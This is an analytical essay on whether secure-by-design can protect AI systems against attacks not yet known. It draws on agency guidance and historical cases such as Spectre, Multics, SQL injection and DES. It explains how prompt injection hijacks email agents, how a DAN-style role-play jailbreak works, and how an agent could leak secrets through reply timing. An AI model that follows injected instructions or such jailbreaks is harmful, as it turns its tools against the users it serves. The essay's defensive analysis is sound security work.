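# Can secure-by-design work for AI systems when the attack classes are not yet known?

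## What is the argument that security cannot be designed in against unknown attacks?

Secure-by-design means building security into software's structure and default settings before release, instead of adding it after attacks appear. A leading advocate is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US federal agency that helps companies and public bodies defend their networks. CISA holds that the approach applies to artificial intelligence as it does to any other software. Critics answer that a maker cannot design against an attack nobody has thought of, so some part of AI security will always be added late. Jeremiah Grossman, who has worked in web security since the early days of Yahoo, made that case in a short essay in April 2026.

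### What secure-by-design asks of a maker

CISA staff members Lai and Spring set out the agency's view of AI in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*. They start from the premise that "AI is a type of software system" and hold its makers to the same standards CISA sets for all software makers. Makers should treat customers' security as a core business requirement, from the first idea for the product until its withdrawal. The product should also be safe to use out of the box, with little or no configuration and at no real extra cost.

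Some of their examples are mundane. Developers of a program that opens model files should assume the files may carry hostile code, and should write the program in a memory-safe language, which stops it from reading or writing outside its own portion of memory. Flaws in AI products should get public identifiers, as other software flaws do under the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) scheme. The product's bill of materials, the list of components that a buyer can inspect, should include the model and its training data.

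CISA's definition asks for a product that "reasonably protects" against intruders, not one that is immune to them, which is a more modest standard than its critics sometimes suggest. The definition also covers vulnerability management and incident response, so much of the repair done after release already counts as secure-by-design in CISA's sense. The remaining dispute is about how much a maker can settle before release, while the attacks are still unknown.

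### Attack classes, agents and two ways to subvert a model

An attack class is a family of attacks that exploit the same weakness. In SQL injection, the textbook example, a website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form. If the visitor types a fragment of the database language SQL instead of a name, the database runs it. The fragments differ from site to site, but the weakness is always that a visitor's text ends up where the database expects commands. The standard fix works against the whole class because the program sends the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never reads the text as a command.

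The US standards agency NIST (2025) has drawn up a taxonomy of attack classes for AI systems. It sorts attacks on generative models partly by whether the attacker aims to disrupt the service, corrupt its output, extract private information or get around the maker's restrictions on use. It also sorts them by whether the attacker controls the training data, the queries, the documents the model will read, or the model itself.

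Many of the newer attack classes concern LLM agents, which are large language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as email, a browser or a code interpreter. At each step, the model writes output, the surrounding software turns it into a tool call, and the result is added to the model's input for the next step. If the tool fetches a web page or an email from a stranger, the input that the model uses to choose its next action then includes text written by a stranger.

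In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in content that a model reads, so that the model treats the text as an instruction. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with CISA, the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives the example of a phishing email aimed at an agent that monitors a mailbox. The email contains instructions for the agent, which then downloads malware even if the mailbox's owner clicks on nothing.

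NIST attributes the problem to LLMs receiving data and instructions through one channel, and compares the flaw to the one behind SQL injection. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers that comparison risky because it suggests that a similar fix is coming. A database distinguishes commands from values, but in an LLM "there is only ever 'next token'", according to an NCSC official quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. A token is the word or word fragment that the model predicts. Developers can label some text as data or train the model to prioritize instructions, but NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes both as attempts to add this distinction to a technology that does not make it. The agency prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy": a program that holds some authority and that an outsider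 can manipulate into using it.

A jailbreak is an input from the user that gets a model to do what its developer meant it to refuse. A security researcher quoted by SecurityWeek cites DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", as a well-known example. The user asks the model to play a character who has no rules, then makes the forbidden request to that character. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection against an agent, where the damage depends on what the agent's tools can do.

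### Grossman's argument

Grossman (2026), in *AI Security will be Bolted On*, grants that secure-by-design is reasonable advice and then argues that it can only go so far. Set out as premises, the argument is roughly this:

1. Nobody can defend against an attack technique that does not yet exist, or that nobody yet recognises, however much time, money and discipline go into the design.
2. Ordinary software bears this out, since researchers and attackers discovered techniques such as SQL injection only after the technologies concerned were in use.
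3. AI does not change the problem. The list of possible attacks on it is incomplete, so early protections are guesses, and many of the guesses will be wrong.
4. Defenders find out which attacks matter only after deployment, from research, incident response and actual breaches, because attackers settle the matter by what they exploit repeatedly and at scale.
5. Budgets are finite, and a dollar that goes to a theoretical risk is a dollar less for the risks that cause real losses.

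He concludes from these that makers will inevitably add some of AI's security after release, and that the organisations that adapt fastest will do better than those that guessed best at the start. He thinks only a fundamental breakthrough in computer science, such as a solution to the halting problem, would change this.

Grossman's opening premise is absolute ("you cannot defend against attack techniques that do not yet exist"), but his conclusion covers only "some amount" of AI security. The conclusion is much easier to accept, and his practical advice fits it better. He tells defenders to look at where an AI system can take action, reach sensitive data or trigger other systems, and to constrain those paths aggressively. An engineer can make that design decision without having seen the attack. Grossman would probably reply that he means constraints which defenders keep revising as they get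 new evidence, and he does tell them to watch the system in use and act on what they learn. Still, he named the paths in April 2026 without waiting for breaches to reveal them.

Grossman has a commercial interest in this argument. He is chief executive of Root Evidence, which sells vulnerability management, and customers who believe that foresight is mostly guesswork and that loss data are the better guide are likely to buy its product. The company says that under 1% of catalogued software flaws have a proven record of causing financial loss, and its product finds those flaws and puts them first. According to Help Net Security's *Root Evidence puts real-world evidence at the center of vulnerability prioritization* (2026), the product ranks flaws by evidence of exploitation and financial impact rather than by severity scores alone. When the full platform went on sale in July, Root Evidence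 (2026) added a warranty of up to $5 million against losses from a catalogued flaw that it had failed to report.

None of that makes the argument wrong, but it does expose a tension. The company says it was founded because breaches kept happening through "a knowable set of vulnerabilities". If most losses come from flaws that defenders could have known about, then the unimagined attacks that the essay's argument depends on cause the smaller part of the damage.

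### CISA's answer

Lai and Spring's reasoning points the other way, though they were not replying to Grossman. An AI system consists largely of ordinary software, which attackers already know how to break. Someone who wants to change a model's output can craft a strange input that fools the model, or break into the server and change the output there. Protections for the model itself therefore matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure. Lai and Spring add that AI is the "high interest credit card" of technical debt, meaning shortcuts that a developer takes now and has to fix later with more work.

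Lai and Spring acknowledge that some best practices for AI are still taking shape and that attackers will keep changing how they misuse it. They also accept that some problems remain after a maker has done all the standard engineering. Their example is an input that makes an image classifier misidentify an object, so that a car behaves incorrectly or a security camera misses something. Such an input is similar in concept to the malformed input that programmers have long known how to reject, but it differs in practice.

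The 2026 guidance applies the same position to agents. The agencies call AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" and tell organisations to manage them under the security frameworks they already have. CISA (2026) listed that recommendation first when it announced the guidance. The agencies also advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

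"AI is software" is a good argument about servers, files and permissions, but a weaker one about the model, which the NCSC says cannot tell data from instructions. Even where familiar practices plainly apply, somebody still has to show that they work against attacks their inventors never saw.

### Three claims in one argument

Grossman conflates three claims that need different evidence. The first is that no design is complete, so some attack will eventually get past it. The second is that a design gives no protection against attacks its makers had not seen. The third is that a defender does better to spend money on adapting after release.

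Few people in this dispute believe that a design can be complete. In *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, Joyce (2026) told a US House subcommittee on behalf of Google's threat intelligence group that perfection has never been possible in cybersecurity, and also said that Google had practised secure-by-design for more than twenty years. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that existing threat lists may miss some attacks specific to agents, and say that organisations should assume agents may behave unexpectedly. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, NCSC official David C advises reducing the risk and impact of prompt injection instead of hoping for a fix, and says that an LLM may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

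All of them accept that designers cannot foresee every attack, but none concludes that design cannot help. Because someone will eventually fool the model, they recommend that its owner decide in advance what it can access when that happens.

An incomplete design can still protect against an unseen attack. Suppose a company has an agent summarise incoming mail and gives it no tool for sending anything. An attacker finds a phrasing that no filter recognises, and the model follows it. The summary may now be false, so the design was incomplete. But the agent cannot forward the mailbox to the attacker, because the software around the model contains no function for sending mail and no choice of words will add one. (This assumes that the summary itself offers no way out, such as a link that carries private text to the attacker when the reader clicks on it.) The engineer who left out the sending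 tool had to know that the mail was confidential and that outsiders can mislead models, but did not need to know the phrasing.

Grossman's opening premise is close to a truism if "defend against" means recognising a technique and blocking it, but it is false in at least some cases if the phrase means limiting what the technique can achieve.

Jack Cable makes a similar point about ordinary software flaws. He helped build CISA's Secure by Design initiative and now runs Corridor, which sells security for AI coding tools, so he too has a product that benefits from his view. In *The AI bugpocalypse is here. Now what?*, Cable (2026) distinguishes a new flaw from a new kind of flaw, and argues that a control against a whole kind also covers the flaws of that kind that nobody has found yet. The conference's write-up of his talk gives the example of a program that asks for the fourth byte of a three-byte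 packet. A carelessly written C program may read whatever lies next in memory, which could be a password. In Rust, a memory-safe language, the equivalent lookup returns "none" however the attacker provoked the request.

The claim about money could be false as well, even with every design incomplete. At a workshop that the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019) records, the machine-learning researcher Nicolas Papernot quoted a rule from the computer scientist Butler Lampson: practical security weighs the cost of protection against the risk of loss, where

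risk of loss = probability of a loss × cost of recovering from it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the mail agent has a 5% chance of being hijacked each year, and that a hijacked agent able to send mail would cost the company $1 million. The expected loss is $50,000 a year. If removing the sending tool reduces the damage to $100,000, the expected loss falls to $5,000, so the restriction is worth up to $45,000 a year to the company, whichever attack occurs. Grossman could fairly object that nobody knows the probability before release, but the restriction cuts the expected loss by nine tenths at any probability, and the size of the damage depends mostly on what the agent can reach, which its designer knows. Where a restriction is expensive and the probability is tiny, he may well be right to wait.

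Waiting also has risks. In his written testimony to the same House hearing, Cable said that Anthropic had used its Mythos model to find and disclose more than 1,500 software vulnerabilities, of which only 6% had fixes by 22 May 2026. This is an early figure for ordinary software, but it suggests that a plan to adapt quickly after release depends on a repair process that is often slow.

### Three degrees of "unknown"

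Grossman uses "unknown" for situations that are not much alike, and a design may cope well with one and badly with another.

The mildest case is a new variant, an unseen attack that belongs to a class researchers have already described. A prompt injection might arrive in a calendar invitation instead of an email, or in a language that the filter's makers never tested. A filter that looks for familiar phrasings may well miss it, but a limit on the agent's tools still works because it does not depend on the wording. Grossman's premise is weakest here. Cable testified that attackers generally stay within classes that are decades old, and that even Mythos finds buffer overflows, which date from 1972.

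A harder case is a new attack class that breaks a known security principle, because the principle would have given designers some warning of a weakness nobody had yet described. Prompt injection was arguably such a case when developers built the first applications on LLMs. The attack was new, but the danger of mixing data with commands was familiar from SQL injection. Many of the relevant principles go back to a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder on protecting information in computers, and Papernot told the workshop that all of the paper's principles are relevant to his work in secure machine learning. They include complete mediation (checking every access) and least privilege (giving each component only the access its task needs). Applying least privilege to an early LLM agent would have limited the damage from prompt injection, even before the attack was named.

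Hindsight is a danger in this category, because after almost any attack somebody can find a principle that it violated. A fair test is whether the principle would have led designers to build a particular restriction before the attack. "Check every access" passes because it specifies where the checks go, but "Be careful with untrusted input" probably fails.

The hardest case is a new attack class that uses a channel the designers did not model. For example, an agent's software might inspect every message it sends but ignore how long each reply takes. An attacker who controls the agent's behaviour could have it answer quickly for a one and slowly for a zero, and read out a secret bit by bit. Engineers call such a path a side channel, because information leaks through something the design did not treat as communication. Every permission check may work correctly and still miss the leak, because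 the agent needs no permission to delay a reply.

Mathematical proof does not remove this difficulty. Wenke Lee, another participant in the National Academies workshop, observed that an attack may lie in a region the model does not cover, and that provable robustness is limited by its assumptions. The proofs Zico Kolter had presented there covered small changes to an image. Bo Li, on the same panel, had shown a stop sign with black and white rectangles stuck to it, which an object detector misidentified as a 45 mph speed limit sign until the car was very close. A guarantee about small changes does not cover changes as conspicuous as those rectangles. Kolter accepted Lee's point but thought that a system could still do well when its assumptions fit the world only roughly. Another researcher, Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, said it was still unclear whether anyone could validate such approximate models.

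## Has a design ever stopped an attack that was unknown when it was made?

At least one design has stopped an attack that was unknown when the design was made. Google's engineers began separating websites from one another inside the Chrome browser years before anyone published the Spectre attacks on computer processors, and this separation became Chrome's main defence against them. Multics, a 1960s operating system, is probably another example. A cipher that IBM designed in the 1970s is a mixed case, and SQL injection is mostly a case of failure.

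For several of the attacks Grossman lists, the people who built the vulnerable software did not use research that already existed. This contradicts his account that nobody anticipated the attacks when the underlying technologies were new, "because the research and playbook did not exist yet".

### Chrome's Site Isolation and the Spectre attacks

A browser runs untrusted code, often from several websites at once. Chrome loads web pages in renderer processes, which turn a page's code into what the user sees. The operating system gives each process its own memory and normally stops it from reading any other's. Until 2018, Chrome often put several websites in one process. If a news page contained a frame from another site, both usually ran in the same process, and only checks in the renderer's code kept one site from reading the other's data. An attacker who found a bug in that code could get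 past the checks. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Google gave each site its own process, originally to contain such bugs.

Spectre needs no bug in the browser. Processors save time by working ahead. Suppose a program checks that a position lies within a list before it reads the item there. If the list's length is slow to arrive from memory, the processor predicts that the check will pass, as it did the last few times, and carries on. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that traces of the discarded work survive. The attacker first supplies valid positions, so the processor learns to predict a pass, and then supplies a position far outside the list, where a secret byte is stored. Working ahead, the processor reads the secret and uses its value to pick one of 256 places in a second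 list to fetch. It then discards the results, but the fetched item stays in the cache, a small and fast store of recently used data. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 places, and the fast one reveals the byte.

Researchers already knew that cache timing could leak secrets, but they had missed that work the processor throws away could leak them too. Kocher and colleagues note that people had assumed this discarded work was harmless. They also wrote an attack in JavaScript, the language of code on web pages, that read the memory of the browser process running it. For a browser designer, this was the hardest kind of unknown, a new class of attack through a channel that the design did not model.

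Chrome's engineers began work on Site Isolation well before Spectre was published. Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document* lists talks from a project summit in January 2015, three years earlier, and academic prototypes had separated websites by process as early as 2008. An optional version of Site Isolation reached users in December 2017, but that date is weaker evidence because Google's Project Zero team had discovered Spectre independently, so some people at the company knew about it before the public did. The 2015 talks are better evidence, and they fit the statement in Google's *Mitigating Spectre with Site Isolation in Chrome* (2018) that the team had pursued the change "for several years, independently of Spectre". By July 2018 Google had turned on Site Isolation for 99% of desktop users.

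Browser makers also tried two retrofits aimed at the attack itself. They made the clocks available to web pages less precise, in some cases rounding them to a full millisecond, because the attacker has to time reads from the cache. Reis and colleagues judge this ineffective, since a web page can build its own clock in many ways and an attacker can amplify the timing difference until a coarse clock can measure it. Browser makers also changed how browsers translate JavaScript, to stop the processor from working ahead into data it should not reach. These changes slowed some programs by up to 15%, and researchers kept finding variants of the attack that they did not cover.

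Site Isolation assumes an attack may succeed and moves the data worth stealing out of the memory the attacker can read, without changing the clock or the guessing. Canella and colleagues (2018) write in *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* that even an attacker with arbitrary memory reads gets data only from their own process. *ret2spec* (2018), which describes a later variant of Spectre, reaches the same conclusion about giving each site its own process. Reis and colleagues checked the design against the variants that Canella and colleagues had catalogued and found that it stopped every applicable one that targets data inside the attacker's process. Chrome then restored the precise clocks and removed the changes to JavaScript.

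Site Isolation was originally designed to stop bugs that let one site read another's pages. Reis and colleagues found 94 such bugs reported between 2014 and 2018. The design also blocks this type of bug, whatever its details, though it leaves some data unprotected.

The most convincing evidence came later, from a browser that lacked the design. Kim, Genkin and Yarom, in *SLAP*, found that Apple's M2 and some later processors guess which memory address a program will read next, a feature they did not find in the older M1. They used it to build a web page that could read a Gmail inbox open in Safari, Apple's browser. The same attack failed on Chrome and Firefox, which Open Web Advocacy's *SLAP and FLOP* attributes to the separation of sites. (The group campaigns against Apple's browser rules, so it has reason to stress the point.) A related attack, FLOP, can also reach Chrome, according to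 *Security vulnerabilities discovered in Apple processors* from CASA, a research centre in Bochum. But Claburn reported for The Register that in Chrome, Site Isolation requires the attacker's page to be on the same registered domain as its target. Chrome's engineers had built Site Isolation before Apple sold any processor with the feature that SLAP exploits.

Site Isolation is limited because it relies on the operating system and hardware to keep processes apart, and some attacks related to Spectre can read the memory of other processes or of the operating system's core. Those attacks need separate fixes. Images and scripts from other sites also still enter a page's process, because the web depends on them. Chrome filters out other sites' documents and data files, but if it cannot confirm what a file is, it lets the file through so that existing websites keep working. On phones, Google at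 first isolated only sites that users log into, and only on devices with at least 2 GB of memory.

Grossman might fairly cite this episode as support for his view, because Site Isolation was a retrofit. Chrome was about ten years old when it became the default, and the change touched roughly 450,000 lines of code. Reis and colleagues say that Spectre made the work more urgent. Mozilla had no such project far enough along, and The Hacker News (2021) reported that it was still rolling out its own version for Firefox in May 2021, more than three years after Spectre. The case shows that a design can protect against an attack its makers had not seen, but it gives no reason to think that makers usually do such work before release.

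### Multics and the buffer overflow

Buffer overflows are on Grossman's list. In a buffer overflow, a program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for an input, receives a longer one and copies all of it, overwriting the adjacent memory. In many systems, that memory holds a return address, the location where the processor continues when the current routine ends. An attacker who overwrites this address can make the processor run code hidden in the input.

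Multics largely avoided the problem. Its designers conceived it in 1965 as a large shared computer whose users might have conflicting interests, and they made security a primary goal from the start. Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, looked back on an attempt to break into it that they had published for the US Air Force in 1974. They report that the published history of Multics security problems contains "essentially no buffer overflows", and they explain why:

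- Programmers wrote Multics mostly in PL/I, a language in which every piece of text has a declared maximum length. When a program copies text that is too long, the compiled code cuts it off. In C, a program finds the end of a text by searching for a zero byte, and nothing in the language stops a copy from running past the space available.
- The hardware did not execute memory marked as data, so code hidden in an input would not run.
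- Multics divided memory into segments, and an attempt to go past the end of one almost always caused an error instead of reaching the next.
- The stack, where the return addresses are, grew in the opposite direction from most machines'. An overflow ran into unused space and missed the current return address.

Karger and Schell stress that these features made overflows much less likely, not impossible.

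Karger and Schell do not say that anyone chose PL/I with overflows in mind, so the designers may not have foreseen the attack. Either somebody anticipated buffer overflows in the 1960s, or the design limited an attack its designers had not thought of, and both possibilities count against Grossman's argument. A sceptic could object that Multics ran at few sites and so attracted few attackers, which would make a short list of published overflows weaker evidence. The objection is reasonable, but Karger and Schell were capable attackers with time and access, and their explanation rests on how the machine worked as well as on what people reported.

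Multics was far from secure in other respects. The 1974 review found serious vulnerabilities, and Multicians, a website about the system's history, mentions a bug in how Multics handled arguments passed between programs. Karger and Schell also planted a hidden trap door in the development system at Honeywell, the maker of Multics, and Honeywell then shipped the trap door to a machine at the Pentagon. Checking the length of every text could not stop this attack, because the malicious code arrived as part of the official product.

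*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), an October 1972 report to the US Air Force on what its computers would need, also described the weakness. Shostack + Friends Blog (2008) quotes a passage about a routine that "does not check the source and destination addresses properly". A user could exploit it to overwrite part of the monitor (the program that controls the machine), inject code and take over. C was still being developed at Bell Labs at the time, and nearly all the C programs that attackers later broke into through overflows were written after the report.

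Anderson's passage describes unchecked copying in general. It does not describe overwriting a return address, and a reader in 1972 could not have learned from it how to do everything on Grossman's list. But seven of the ten techniques on that list (buffer overflows, off-by-one errors, NOP sleds, return-oriented programming, heap spraying, use-after-free and heap overflows) either make a program misuse its own memory or help exploit such misuse. Attackers invented many of them over the following decades. Grossman is right that nobody knew all the techniques, but a designer did not need to know them all to write software that checks where it reads and writes.

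Return-oriented programming is a good test of that claim because it gets around one of the Multics protections. If the hardware will not run injected code, the attacker can string together fragments of code that the program already contains. As Kocher and colleagues describe the technique, the attacker starts with a buffer overflow that writes the addresses of these fragments onto the stack. Marking memory as data would therefore not have stopped the attack, but cutting off over-long text would have, by preventing the overflow.

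### SQL injection and a cure that waited

SQL injection suits Grossman's argument better. Companies had used SQL databases for about two decades before Phrack, an online hacker magazine, described the attack in 1998. Below, a vulnerable program's own code comes first, followed by the command that reaches the database when a visitor types `' OR '1'='1` into the name field:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + typed_text + "'"
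SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'
```

The programmer wanted one user's record. The visitor's quotation mark ends the name early, and the rest of the typed text becomes part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the condition is true for every row, and the database returns every user's record.

The standard fix is a parameterised query, in which the program sends `SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?` and supplies the typed text separately. The database then searches for a person whose name is literally `' OR '1'='1` and finds nobody. It treats any other fragment of SQL the visitor types as a name too, including one that no attacker has thought of yet.

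Java's standard database library already offered parameterised queries in 1997, a year before the Phrack article, so they were not a response to the attack. Programmers had other reasons to use them, such as running the same query many times with different values. Yet websites went on building queries by joining text for years. David C says in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that attacks peaked around 2010, that it took a decade of compromises and data leaks to bring better defaults and approaches, and that SQL injection is now rare in websites.

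Grossman is right about the years before 1998, when web developers had no public description of SQL injection, and about the way the industry learned. But according to David C, the attacks peaked about twelve years after that description was published. During those years a fix was available and most developers did not apply it, so more research into unknown attacks would have done little for them. A change in the tools eventually helped, because it made even developers who had never heard of SQL injection likely to write the safe version.

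Least privilege, an older principle, could also have limited the damage. David C notes that a single field on a web page could let an attacker read or change an entire database. That is possible only if the website's account has access to the entire database. A designer who followed least privilege would have given a product search page access only to the product list. An attacker could still have injected a command there, but not one that returned customers' passwords.

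### DES and two ways to attack a cipher

Grossman also points out that researchers still find flaws in encryption algorithms years after their approval. An IBM team developed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, and the US government adopted it in 1977. DES is a good test case because one of its designers later explained what the team had known. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, disclosed design rules that IBM had kept secret for almost twenty years.

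DES encrypts a message in 64-bit blocks with a 56-bit secret key, using sixteen similar steps called rounds. In each round, eight lookup tables known as S-boxes turn groups of six bits into groups of four. The S-boxes are the only nonlinear part of the cipher. Without them, each output bit would be a sum of message bits and key bits, and an attacker could work out the key by solving equations.

Differential cryptanalysis is an attack that looks at pairs of messages. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt two messages, *a* and *b*, that differ in a known way. Before each S-box, DES combines the message bits with key bits *k* by an operation written ⊕, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. The attacker does not know *k*, but it drops out of the difference:

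(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

The attacker therefore knows how the two inputs to the S-box differ and can predict, with some probability, how the outputs will differ. By following the most likely differences through the rounds, the attacker eventually finds a pair of messages that behaves as predicted, and that pair reveals something about the key.

IBM's team chose the S-boxes to make such predictions fail. In the pattern that favours the attacker most, three neighbouring S-boxes have to produce no difference at all in every second round, and the probability of that is

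7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 = 35/8192, or about 0.0043.

An attacker who uses the best known shortcuts has to match the two-round pattern six times in a row to cover twelve rounds. The probability of this is (35/8192)⁶, or about 1 in 2⁴⁷. That agrees with the estimate by the cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir that their attack needs about 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, or more than a thousand terabytes of text.

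According to Coppersmith, one of the designers of DES, the IBM team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and designed the cipher to resist it. The team kept the attack secret after discussions with the US National Security Agency, because it worked against many other ciphers, and it was new to the public when Biham and Shamir began publishing it around 1990. Coppersmith's account is a recollection, and he says he has strong opinions about DES, but it has some independent support because outside researchers had worked out several of the design rules from the published tables. DES's resistance to differential cryptanalysis is therefore not an example of a design that stopped an unknown attack.

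Linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui presented in 1993, is a better test. Matsui looked for combinations of message bits, encrypted bits and key bits whose sum is 0 slightly more or slightly less than half the time. With enough messages, this bias reveals key bits. The attacker has to know the messages but not choose them. *On the Complexity of Matsui's Attack* (Junod, 2001) puts the data requirement at 2⁴³ known messages with their encrypted versions, and still calls the method the most powerful attack on DES. At eight bytes a message, that is about 70 terabytes of text. Matsui ran the attack on twelve computers and recovered a key in fifty days, forty of which were spent producing the messages.

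The designers apparently did not know of Matsui's attack, which Coppersmith treats as new, and he recalls no design rule that fully addressed it. But he credits one rule with part of DES's resistance. The team had required that no single output bit of an S-box come close to a linear function of the input bits, on the general principle that a nearly linear cipher is weak. Extending the rule to combinations of output bits would have given more protection, as would larger S-boxes or extra rounds. However, the S-boxes were already as large as the team could manage if the whole cipher was to fit on one chip in 1974.

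In 1994 Coppersmith still thought it much easier to try every possible key than to collect the text that Matsui's attack needed. He was right that trying keys would be what defeated DES. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found a DES key this way in under three days. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had warned in the 1970s that a 56-bit key was too short to withstand such a search.

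### Attacks that nobody knew and attacks that people ignored

Grossman writes that these attacks surprised people "not because people were careless". That seems right for Spectre, and probably for linear cryptanalysis too, because the designers of processors and of DES could not have looked up the attacks.

Differential cryptanalysis is a different case because a few people already knew about it and kept it secret. Their own cipher was safe, but designers elsewhere had no warning. Coppersmith mentions FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT. Researchers used the same family of ideas to break a four-round version in 1988 and an eight-round version in 1990. Shostack + Friends Blog argues that secrecy did similar harm with buffer overflows. In that account, defences became common in compilers and operating systems only after a hacker known as Aleph One discussed the technique openly, more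 than twenty years after Anderson's report. Access to what others had already found would have helped NTT's designers and the programmers of the 1980s more than better foresight.

Neglect also contributed to buffer overflows. Karger and Schell observe that the processors in ordinary personal computers had features that could stop data from running as code, but that many operating systems did not use them until shortly before 2002. The same processors could divide memory into segments, as Multics had, but almost nobody used that either. SQL injection after 1998 and the short DES key were also cases of neglect.

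Grossman could answer that this is easy to say in hindsight. Anderson's passage was one paragraph in a long report, and a manager in 1972 had no way to know that this weakness, out of all those that experts worried about, would cause decades of losses. That is a serious argument, but it is now about priorities rather than unknown attacks, and it gives little support to waiting. With SQL injection, developers could have switched to parameterised queries by rewriting some code, but the industry instead adapted through a decade of breaches.

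### What the successful designs took away

Each design that worked removed something the attacker needed, though none could recognise the attack. Site Isolation put other websites' data out of the attacker's reach. PL/I stopped copies from running past the end of their space. Parameterised queries kept typed text from becoming part of a command. The DES rule about linearity reduced the regularity that Matsui's method depends on, but didn't remove it.

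A design protects much better when the attacker can't find a substitute for what the designer removed. Web pages could build new clocks when browser makers made the existing ones less precise, and return-oriented programming replaced injected code with code already in memory. But an attacker who wants the contents of a Gmail inbox can't use anything else instead. If that data is not in the process under attack, the attacker has to break into another process, which is a different and usually harder task.

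These cases were hand-picked, so they cannot show how often a design holds against a new class of attack. Landwehr, Bull and colleagues gave the same warning in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* about their 50 documented flaws, which were not a random sample, and four famous cases are a much worse sample. One clear success refutes the claim that no design can stop an unknown attack, but even a hundred would not give the success rate. The record could overstate that rate, because engineers tend to write papers about the boundaries that turned out to matter and not about the ones attackers bypassed. It could also understate the rate, because when a design prevents an attack that nobody ever discovers, there is no incident to count.

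## How often is a new attack really new, and is AI changing that?

Grossman's argument is strongest for new attack classes, so how much it should worry the makers of AI systems depends on how much of the harm those classes cause. Nobody has measured that directly, but security teams count attacks, and their counts for ordinary software suggest that new classes are rare. The counts for AI agents are less reliable, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as one attack.

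### Zero-days mostly exploit old weaknesses

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before its maker has released a fix. New attack classes should be most likely to appear among zero-days, because the users of zero-days include state spy agencies with money for research. Stone (2022), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, reviewed the 58 zero-days that defenders detected and disclosed that year and judged only two of them novel. Thirty-nine of the 58 corrupted memory, mostly in familiar ways such as using memory that the program had already released (17 cases).

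Both novel exploits belonged to FORCEDENTRY, an attack on iPhones that came through Apple's iMessage and needed no click from the victim. The first began with an integer overflow, a well-known flaw in which a number grows too large for the space reserved for it. The attackers then used more than 70,000 commands of an image format to build a small working computer inside the image decoder, which ran the next stage of the attack. The second exploit used only logic errors to escape the sandbox, which limits what a compromised program can reach. Stone had seen that before, though rarely. Neither exploit clearly used a weakness that nobody had described, so on a strict reading there may have been no new classes in 2021.

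Stone acknowledges that defenders may keep finding the same patterns because those are the ones they know how to detect. Only 5 of the 58 had a public sample of the exploit, so for most of the others Stone could study the flaw but not how attackers had used it. Stone would therefore often have missed a new technique applied to an old flaw.

Reviews of the years before and after show the same pattern. Google Project Zero's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021) found that 6 of 24 zero-days were closely related to flaws already public, and that attackers sometimes had to change only a line or two of code. For 2022, Google (2023) counted 17 variants of earlier flaws among 41 zero-days. In these reviews, "variant" means nearly the same flaw again. For example, Microsoft had fixed a Windows flaw incompletely, and attackers found a way around the patch. The other 24 flaws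 of 2022 were not variants in this sense, but they did not necessarily belong to new classes.

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 zero-days from 2025. It attributes roughly 35% of them to memory-safety flaws and describes the year's flaws as "known, yet prolific, problems". SQL injection was still common in the web-facing appliances that companies install on their networks. But spyware vendors found new techniques for getting past recent security boundaries on phones, and one Android flaw belonged to a class that "may be new publicly", although attackers had used the same route into the system before.

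These are all counts of attacks, and harm could be distributed quite differently. A single new class can expose almost everyone at once, as Spectre did. But Project Zero's records, which go back to 2014, contained no known zero-day attack through a processor flaw by the time of Stone's review. Most of the harm from Spectre, the most famous new class of the period, seems to have come from defending against it.

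### What happened when Android closed off a class

If most attacks reuse old classes, a design that removes one of those classes should prevent many attacks nobody has found yet. Some evidence comes from Android, where Google has been writing more and more of the new low-level code in Rust instead of C and C++. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports that memory-safety flaws fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 for the first time, compared with an industry norm of about 70%.

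Android contains roughly 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google has found one potential memory-safety flaw, or 0.2 per million lines. Its C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 per million. The comparison probably makes Rust look safer than it is, because people have had much longer to search the older code, and a rate based on one flaw is unreliable. But even if another hundred flaws were found in the Rust code, its rate would still be only about a fiftieth of the older code's.

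That one flaw was a buffer overflow in an image library, written in "unsafe" Rust, the roughly 4% of the code where programmers can do things the compiler cannot check. Google caught it before release. Android's memory allocator would have blocked an attack anyway, because it puts guard pages around large blocks of memory, and a program that runs into one crashes before an attacker can use the overflow.

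Attackers who can no longer use one old class of attack seem to try other old classes before inventing a new one. Memory corruption made up 67% of the zero-days in Stone's count and about 35% in Charrier's, although different teams made the two counts and the later one includes many more business products. Much of the remainder in 2025 consisted of command injection, faulty access checks and logic errors, which are also old classes.

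### Eleven attacks on AI agents

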